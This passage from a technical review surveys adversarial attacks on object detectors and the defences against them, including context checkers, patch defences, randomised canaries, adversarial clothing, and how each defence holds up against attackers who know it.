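A detector that reports a cow on a motorway may be right, even though cows are rarely seen there. SCENE-BERT could still raise an alarm, because it scores the whole image by its least likely object.

Unusual combinations are common in ordinary photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how strongly objects are associated with scenes, using the earlier formula for normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) with a type of scene in place of one of the two labels. A value of 0 still means that the two occur together as often as chance predicts. To estimate the values, they ran a detector on about 1.8 million photographs from 365 types of scene. Pizza and a pizzeria score +0.87, pizza and an indoor pub about 0, and pizza and a Zen garden −0.18.

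They then scored 36,335 objects in unmodified COCO photographs. The lowest fifth had NPMI values between −0.42 and −0.14. For a pairing found in 1 of 10,000 images, an NPMI of −0.14 means it occurs about a quarter as often as chance predicts. A classifier assigned the scene types and will have made mistakes, so some of these objects may not actually be out of place.

Detectors also perform worst on this fifth. Compared with the middle fifth, average precision (AP) was 23% to 35% lower and missed objects were 29% to 66% more common. In an unusual scene, the detector is therefore more likely to miss objects, and a context checker is more likely to flag the ones it does find as suspect.

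Which combinations count as unusual also depends on the detector used to calculate the NPMI values. When Zlotnikov and colleagues recalculated them using five other detectors, the correlations with the original values were between 0.68 and 0.78. The overall pattern was similar, but a checker built from one set of values would sometimes flag combinations that another would accept.

These false alarms could occur in emergencies, since an animal or a person lying on a motorway is both unusual and urgent. Real attacks are presumably rare, so an operator who ignores every detection that the context check flags would probably discard more real emergencies than fake objects.

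### Suspicion that falls on a neighbour

In one example described earlier, SCEME wrongly flagged a person after an attack made the detector mislabel a nearby horse. This happened even though Li and colleagues had set the threshold for a false positive rate of only 0.2%. They say such mistakes are rare because the person's appearance and other relations usually outweigh one bad message, but they don't give a rate.

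If the alarm applies to the whole image, the mistake is harmless, because the image really is under attack. The mistake matters if the system acts on the flagged region. For example, if the system discarded the person's box, an attack on a horse would cause it to miss the person.

A check that uses only labels has a more basic problem in images with two objects. Yin and colleagues illustrate SCENE-BERT with an attacked image in which the detector reports a bus and a toothbrush. The model predicts a traffic signal alongside the bus and a cup alongside the toothbrush, so both objects fail the check and the labels don't show which one is false. With more objects, the correct labels are usually consistent with one another, which makes the false one easier to identify.

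### A patch that hides objects it doesn't touch

These failures concern a separate checker, but detectors use context too, and attackers can exploit this. Saha and colleagues digitally placed a 100×100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416×416 images, covering less than 6% of each image. They used only images in which the patch didn't overlap any object of the category they wanted to hide.

They optimised the patch to lower the probability of that category wherever such an object was present. When calculating mAP, they ignored false detections at the patch, so the drops in mAP come from objects elsewhere in the image. Optimising a new patch for each image reduced YOLOv2's mAP on PASCAL VOC by about 21 points. A single reusable patch per category did equally well on images not used to make it, reducing mAP from 76.9 to 56.2.

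The effect varied greatly between categories. The reusable patch for aeroplanes reduced AP from 79.3 to 29.7, while the one for dining tables had almost no effect. Saha and colleagues also tested patches on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, where they reduced AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

These optimised patches seem to exploit the influence of distant pixels on the detector's predictions, rather than what it has learned about scenes. A white square, random noise and a patch showing an out-of-place object each changed mAP by less than 0.4 points. If the detector relied on whether an aeroplane suited its surroundings, the out-of-place object might have had a larger effect.

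### Training a detector to use less context

Grad-Defense, the defence described earlier, penalises this distant influence during training. It takes the detector's confidence in an object, y, and measures how sensitive it is to each position (i, j) in the network's 16th layer:

βᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ|

Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of channel k at that position. The penalty is minus the share of this influence that comes from inside the object's bounding box. If the βᵢⱼ values add up to 30 inside the box and 20 outside it, the share inside is 30/50 = 0.6 and the penalty is −0.6. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss, so the detector lowers its total loss by moving influence into the box. The limit adapts to each object, because a large object has a large box.

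Saha and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, using reusable patches that they made separately for each detector. These are the mAP scores:

| Training | Clean images | With patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial training, 30-step patches | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000-step patches | 64.0 | 41.6 | 22.5 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to input pixels | 65.8 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
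| Images with out-of-place objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Smaller filters after layer 16 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |

Grad-Defense has the best score with a patch and loses less than one point on clean images. The patch still lowers its score by 11 points, so the defence removes only about half of the damage. It helps less against patches made for individual images, raising mAP from 55.4 to 61.3.

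The patch has no effect on the detector with smaller filters, whose later layers can't combine information from different positions. The patch's influence must therefore spread mainly through those later layers, which Grad-Defense also targets. Grad-Defense only discourages distant influence, whereas the smaller filters prevent it. However, the smaller filters lower the score on clean images by 17 points, partly because they reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to detect.

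Grad-Defense changes the detector's weights, so any new detector would need the same training. The published results are for YOLOv2, so they don't show how well the penalty would work on a transformer, whose attention layers are designed to relate distant parts of an image.

### Changing the background without an attack

ContextShift, the benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues, tests whether newer detectors depend on context even without an attack. It pastes single objects from COCO photographs onto new backgrounds that contain no other detectable objects. Each object gets 30 backgrounds, one from each band of the NPMI scale, ranging from scenes where it seldom appears to its most typical surroundings.

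The table shows the results for the five detectors. The first column of figures is the AP averaged over the NPMI scale, as a share of the AP on the original photographs:

| Detector | AP retained | Change in missed objects | Change in total predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −35% |
| YOLO26M | 93% | +159% | −36% |
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −44% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −43% |
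| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −31% |

AP fell moderately, by 7% to 22%, but missed objects became much more common. False detections fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors mostly missed objects instead of mislabelling them or detecting ones that weren't there. The last three detectors in the table are transformers, and two of them lost the most AP, so a newer architecture doesn't solve the problem.

The pattern was similar for five ways of blending the object into its background, so careless pasting doesn't seem to explain it. The size of the effect is less certain. When Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds by how similar the words for the object and scene were in spelling, which has nothing to do with appearance, missed objects still increased by 40% to 126%. When they used raw co-occurrence counts, the change ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise. The main figures also give the rare extremes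 of the NPMI scale as much weight as the middle. These figures are good evidence that unfamiliar backgrounds can suppress detections, but a poor estimate of how often this happens in practice.

More typical surroundings did not always help. The next table divides the pasted objects into fifths by NPMI. A candidate is any predicted box that overlaps the object enough, even with a confidence as low as 0.01.

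| NPMI of object and background | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in candidates' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The detectors did best when the object and background occurred together slightly less often than chance predicts. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a very typical background creates expectations about lighting, scale and position that a pasted object doesn't meet. In unmodified photographs, AP was also 6% to 14% lower for the most typical fifth than for the middle fifth. That drop may have a simpler cause, since typical scenes such as bookshelves and bars can contain many small, overlapping objects of the same kind.

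In the least compatible scenes, detectors often produced no candidate box, but the boxes they did produce kept nearly the same confidence. Lowering the detection threshold would therefore recover only some of the missing objects. A checker that searches low-scoring boxes for hidden objects might have nothing to examine, although an attack may not suppress boxes in the same way as a strange background.

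Retraining can slightly reduce a detector's dependence on scene context. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M with about 11,000 altered images added to COCO's 118,000. With swapped backgrounds, the new detector retained 38.5% of its AP, while one retrained without the altered images retained 34.6%. Both figures are far below the 93% in the main test, so the two tests do not appear to be comparable. The new detector's AP on clean images also rose, from 87.7% to 89.9%.

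By contrast, Saha and colleagues' training with out-of-place objects lowered performance on clean images by 11 points. One difference is that they altered the training set as a whole, while Zlotnikov and colleagues added only 9%. Zlotnikov and colleagues' improvement on clean images may have little to do with context, because adding images with shrunken or rotated objects helped about as much. They did not test the retrained detector against patches.

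### Does a separate checker avoid the weakness?

A separate checker limits the harm that misleading context can do. When the detector itself uses context, a distant patch can remove a pedestrian from the output. In SCEME or SCENE-BERT, misleading context can cause a false alarm or a missed attack, but the detector's labels stay the same. This is an improvement if alarms have minor consequences, but much of the advantage disappears if every alarm makes a vehicle brake or discard an object.

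The checker also does not fix the detector's own weakness. A corner patch can still hide every pedestrian, and SCENE-BERT would then receive a list of cars and traffic lights that looks normal. This attack is particularly hard for an output check to catch because it removes one category and is designed not to affect the others.

SCEME has a better chance because it can examine the region where the pedestrian was. But it takes its features from the same network as the detector, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these features can already draw on the entire image. A distant patch could therefore alter the pedestrian's feature, the messages from other regions and the scene feature at once. Their tests don't cover this case, because the perturbations stayed within the attacked object or area of background. When Yin and colleagues perturbed the whole image, SCEME reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95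 for hiding attacks, which suggests that disturbing the surroundings doesn't automatically disable it.

The remaining weakness therefore depends on where the checker gets its context. SCENE-BERT learns what normal scenes look like from human labels, which an attacker can't alter through the image, but its information about the current scene comes entirely from the detector. A checker with its own network or camera would be less affected by the detector's mistakes but would take more resources to run. Another option, suggested earlier, is to add a context checker to a detector trained with Grad-Defense. This combination is worth testing because little accuracy is lost on clean images, but it would still need a way to find hidden objects, since Grad-Defense prevents only about half of the damage.

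## How well do the defences hold against attackers who know them?

Nearly all the results so far come from tests against attackers who knew the detector but did not account for the defence. When attackers do account for it, most defences of both kinds do much worse, and several stop working altogether.

### Why the attacker has to know the defence

An operator can't count on keeping a defence secret. Feng and colleagues point out that attackers can learn about both the detector and its defence through reverse engineering, so in their tests they give the attacker all the code and data. Testing with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence only shows whether an ordinary attack happens to trigger it.

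A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence can be beaten, but a failed one doesn't show that the defence is strong, because the attack may have been poor. RobustDet, for example, looked robust until Li, Chen and Hu attacked it with finer steps.

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples aimed at image classifiers. A year later, they and Anish Athalye circumvented more defences that had seemed strong because of "obfuscated gradients". Most attacks follow the network's gradients, so a defence that makes the gradients useless can appear robust until someone finds a way around this.

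### SCEME against an informed attacker

Four of SCEME's developers later helped to test it in *ADC* against two kinds of informed attacker. One knew everything about the detector, the context model and the auto-encoders. The other knew SCEME's design but not its weights or training data, and trained a copy on similar images.

An attempt succeeded if it fooled the detector and SCEME flagged no region in the image. The threshold was set so that SCEME flagged 10% of clean images. The table shows the product of the paper's separate rates for fooling the detector and for passing SCEME's check. The last column covers a fully informed attacker who could change only the pixels of the target object or area.

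| Dataset and goal | Ignores SCEME | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge, target area only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, miscategorisation | 19% | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| VOC, hiding | 30% | 86% | 74% | 79% |
| VOC, appearing | 39% | 66% | 66% | 33% |
| COCO, miscategorisation | 11% | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| COCO, hiding | 11% | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| COCO, appearing | 15% | 57% | 52% | 39% |

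With full knowledge, attackers' success rate rose from 11–39% to 57–86%. Most of the attacks that still failed did not fool the detector, since attacks that did fool it usually passed SCEME's check. On VOC, 90.5% of miscategorisation attacks that fooled the detector passed the check, as did 96.4% of such appearing attacks, compared with 90% of clean images. At this threshold, SCEME was therefore no better than flagging images at random, and reducing its false alarms would let more attacks through.

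SCEME did make attacks somewhat harder. On VOC, the share of attacks that fooled the detector fell from 97% to 89% for miscategorisation and from 91% to 68% for appearing attacks, because the attacker also had to satisfy SCEME's check. The share stayed at 98.6% for hiding attacks.

Keeping the weights secret gave little protection. The partly informed attacker did about as well as the fully informed one on VOC, except at hiding objects, and only slightly worse on COCO. The attacker's copy had the same design as the original, so these results don't show how well an attacker would do without knowing the design.

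The test in the last column is the closest to a sticker on a stop sign, because the attacker can't alter the rest of the scene. Miscategorisation and appearing attacks became clearly harder, presumably because the unaltered surroundings still didn't fit the false label. Hiding attacks were hardly affected, and did slightly better on COCO. All of these attacks were digital, and printing, distance and light would make an attack with a real sticker harder.

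Attacks on COCO also succeeded less often when an image contained more objects. *ADC* suggests that it is harder to make many objects consistent with one another. Another possible reason is that SCEME flags an image if any one region looks wrong, and crowded images give it more regions to check.

The results can look odd to a person. In one example, the attacker wanted the detector to label a car as a television. The altered image also made the detector report a table in the car park, which *ADC* interprets as making the television more plausible. A television on a table in a car park is no less strange than one without a table, but SCEME accepted it.

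### Checks on the list of labels

An informed attacker can also get past a co-occurrence check by choosing false labels that occur together in ordinary photographs. Cai and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had only one attempt per image and never saw the target's output, but knew which labels occurred together in the target's training data. An attempt succeeded if the chosen object received the intended false label and the whole list of labels passed the check.

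The table shows success rates on VOC images with two to six objects. The larger perturbation was five times the size of the smaller one. "Other detectors" is the average for three detectors that the attacker had no access to.

| Detector and perturbation | Attack that ignores context | Attack that allows for context |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own detector, small | 30% | 71% |
| Attacker's own detector, large | 34% | 93% |
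| Other detectors, small | 16% | 26% |
| Other detectors, large | 28% | 57% |

Attackers who accounted for context succeeded roughly twice as often in most of these tests. The gain was smaller on COCO, where success against other detectors rose from 14% to 19% with the small perturbation and from 29% to 40% with the large one.

An attack developed on one detector often fails to produce the intended label on another, whether or not anything checks the result, so the low rates against other detectors aren't necessarily due to the context check. Attackers who could see the outcome and try again did better. With up to five earlier attempts, their success against the three other detectors averaged 41% with the small perturbation, so limiting how often somebody can submit images may help.

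Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker and target would rarely have the same data, labels and idea of context. They suggest that operators regularly update their training data and label sets and build richer context models. They did not measure how much this would help.

Neither of these studies tested SCENE-BERT, and the 2021 results for it came from attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so it is unclear how well it resists attackers who know about it. It should be harder to evade than a co-occurrence table because it uses the whole list of labels together with their positions. But an attacker who only wants to hide an object may not need to adapt, since SCENE-BERT already misses many ordinary hiding attacks.

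### Patch defences in the 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues also tested their patch defences against attackers with full knowledge of each defence. They conclude that such attackers can "substantially bypass existing defenses", though to varying degrees. PAD held up well, while Segment and Complete was easy to bypass.

The comparison covers the defences without a guarantee. Certified defences rule out adaptive attacks by proof, within their assumptions.

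Zheng and colleagues explain the differences as follows:

- PAD relies on a large, complicated segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to obtain useful gradients.
- DIFFender resists adaptive attacks better than NutNet because it uses a generative model with a random component.
- A smooth patch can avoid local gradient smoothing without losing its effect.
- Z-Mask and Jedi look for properties that patches need in order to work, namely unusually strong activations and dense detail. A patch without these properties is less effective.

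Unlike the ranking, these explanations are arguments rather than measurements. The early history gives reason to doubt the first two, because a defence that merely complicates the gradients may fail against a more persistent attacker. The argument for Z-Mask and Jedi seems better in principle, since it implies a real trade-off for the attacker.

PAD is also too slow for most practical uses, and NutNet, which did best against ordinary attacks, was more vulnerable to informed ones.

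### Random canaries and woodpeckers

Feng and colleagues tested their canaries and woodpeckers against an attacker who knew every detail of the defence, including all the patterns it could use. The detector was YOLOv8, and the attacker made a separate patch for each of 488 images. For comparison, they included an older defence that adds the same trained frame to every image.

| Defence | Images in which the attack got through |
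|---|---|
| Fixed frame | 357 (73%) |
| One canary in a fixed position | 338 (69%) |
| One woodpecker in a fixed position | 228 (47%) |
| Canary chosen from three, on a random side | 0 |
| Woodpecker on a random side | 0 |

A fixed canary is therefore a weak defence once the attacker knows it. Randomising it had a large effect, even with only three canaries and two positions to choose from. The attacker used more than 900 hours of computing time on the random canaries. Another 200 images, made with a type of attack not used to develop the canaries and woodpeckers, also failed to get past the random versions.

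But the zeros are hard to interpret. A patch designed for a woodpecker on the left got through in 47% of images. If the defence chose the left or the right at random, the same patch should get through roughly half as often, because the woodpecker would be in the expected place half the time. Feng and colleagues may have counted an attack as successful only if it beat every arrangement, in which case a real attacker would sometimes get through by luck. Alternatively, attacks designed against both sides at once may have failed against each.

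Luck helps an attacker less in video, because the defence can choose a new arrangement for every frame and the attacker must pass every check to stay hidden. If the attacker had a 50% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, only about 3% of attacks would pass five in a row.

An informed attacker could also try to suppress the low-scoring boxes, because the defence accepts an image without them. In a test on 40 images, this required enlarging the patch from an average of 22% of the target's area to 105%. Feng and colleagues argue that such a patch would be too conspicuous to use. That may be true of a printed board, but the argument is much less convincing for clothing.

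### One set of clothes against nine defences

Most defences against physical attacks are designed for patches, which *PBCAT* (Li, 2025) describes as only the simplest form of such attacks. Adversarial clothes can cover most of a person's body and still look fairly natural. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine context-agnostic defences against printed shirts and trousers.

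Feature norm clipping, one of the nine defences, limits unusually strong features inside the detector. In an experiment with patches of different sizes, it worked reasonably well against patches of the usual size, even when the attacker knew about it. When the patch's sides were 50% longer, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

Two people then wore the clothes and turned around in front of a camera so that it recorded them from all sides. The detector was Faster R-CNN, and an attack succeeded in a frame if the detector failed to locate the person. The table compares clothes whose makers knew only the undefended detector with clothes whose makers also knew two defences, feature norm clipping and adversarial training.

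| Defence | Success of clothes made without knowledge of a defence | Success of clothes made with knowledge of two defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Feature norm clipping | 95% | 98% |
| Segment and Complete | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy | 92% | 95% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 28% | 83% |
| Fixed defensive frame | 73% | 81% |
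| Information-distribution filter | 25% | 70% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |

The second set of clothes beat all nine defences in most frames, although its designers had taken only two of them into account. Seen from the front, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. The defences did best when the person stood sideways and less of the pattern was visible.

Adversarial training shows most clearly why the attacker's knowledge matters. It reduced the success rate of the first set of clothes from 96% to 5%. Against the second set, it failed about two-thirds of the time, which was still the best result among the nine defences. The detector had been trained only on small perturbations, so training on patches or clothes might have worked better.

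Local gradient smoothing and the information-distribution filter, which looks for areas with dense detail, also did much worse against the second set, even though the attacker had not accounted for either of them. A pattern that beats one defence may therefore beat others its designer never considered.

These results also conflict with some of the findings for patches. NAPGuard was among the best defences in Zheng and colleagues' main comparison but made no difference here. Jedi, which they considered relatively robust in principle, failed in 88% of frames. Zhang and colleagues used only two wearers and, for the physical tests, one detector. The exact percentages could therefore easily change, but so many large effects are much less likely to disappear.

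None of the nine defences uses scene context, and the study did not include canaries. Adversarial clothes cover about as much of a person as the oversized patches that suppressed the low-scoring boxes, so the clothes may evade canaries too.

### Does it help to keep the checker separate?

The attack in *ADC* succeeded against SCEME even though SCEME's checker is separate from the detector. A separate checker seems safer because the attacker has to fool two systems instead of one, and there may be no gradients connecting them, which makes them harder to attack together. No gradients connect SCEME's auto-encoders to the detector, and *ADC* describes this as an obstacle for the attacker.

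Feng and colleagues attacked DetectorGuard's second network together with the detector and report that this was not difficult, though they give no figures. Segment and Complete and NAPGuard also use their own networks to find patches, and neither helped against the adversarial clothes.

Separating a checker from the detector doesn't protect the checker from an attacker who can study both or build a good imitation, whether the defence is context-aware or context-agnostic.

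SCENE-BERT is more separate, because it never receives the image. An attacker can therefore only evade it with a plausible combination of labels. However, the attacker can guess many such combinations without access to SCENE-BERT, by counting which objects occur together in public photographs.

Random choices made during the check seem to offer better protection than separation, because even an attacker with all the code can't know them in advance. Feng and colleagues' results support this, but they tested their own defence, so an independent attempt to break it would be more convincing.

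### Does combining the two kinds raise the attacker's cost?

Cai and colleagues tested one combination, in which the system compressed each image as a JPEG before running the detector and the co-occurrence check. Compression removes some fine detail, so it is a simple context-agnostic defence. The attacker had not allowed for it. These are the success rates for the attack that allows for context:

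| Detector and perturbation | Context check only | Context check and compression |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own detector, small | 71% | 56% |
| Attacker's own detector, large | 93% | 89% |
| Other detectors, small | 26% | 17% |
| Other detectors, large | 57% | 49% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that compression fails against their attack. That is fair for large perturbations, but with small ones, compression reduced the attack's success against other detectors by about a third. The compression was mild, and stronger compression might remove more of the perturbation but also lower the detector's accuracy. An attacker who knew about the compression might recover some of the lost success.

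In the clothing study, clothes designed to beat both adversarial training and feature norm clipping were less effective against adversarial training than clothes designed only for that defence, beating it in 65% of frames rather than 77%. For feature norm clipping, the difference was less than one percentage point. Each defence was tested on a separate version of the detector, and a single detector with both might be harder to beat.

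In principle, context-aware and context-agnostic defences should complement each other, because a context check limits which false labels the attacker can use, while a patch defence limits what the pattern can look like. The results for SCEME suggest that context helps most against miscategorisation and appearing attacks, particularly when the attacker can alter only one object. Canaries are designed mainly for hiding attacks, where context helps least.

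It would therefore be reasonable to test SCEME and random canaries together, although the combination would raise more false alarms than either check alone. These studies don't include such a test.
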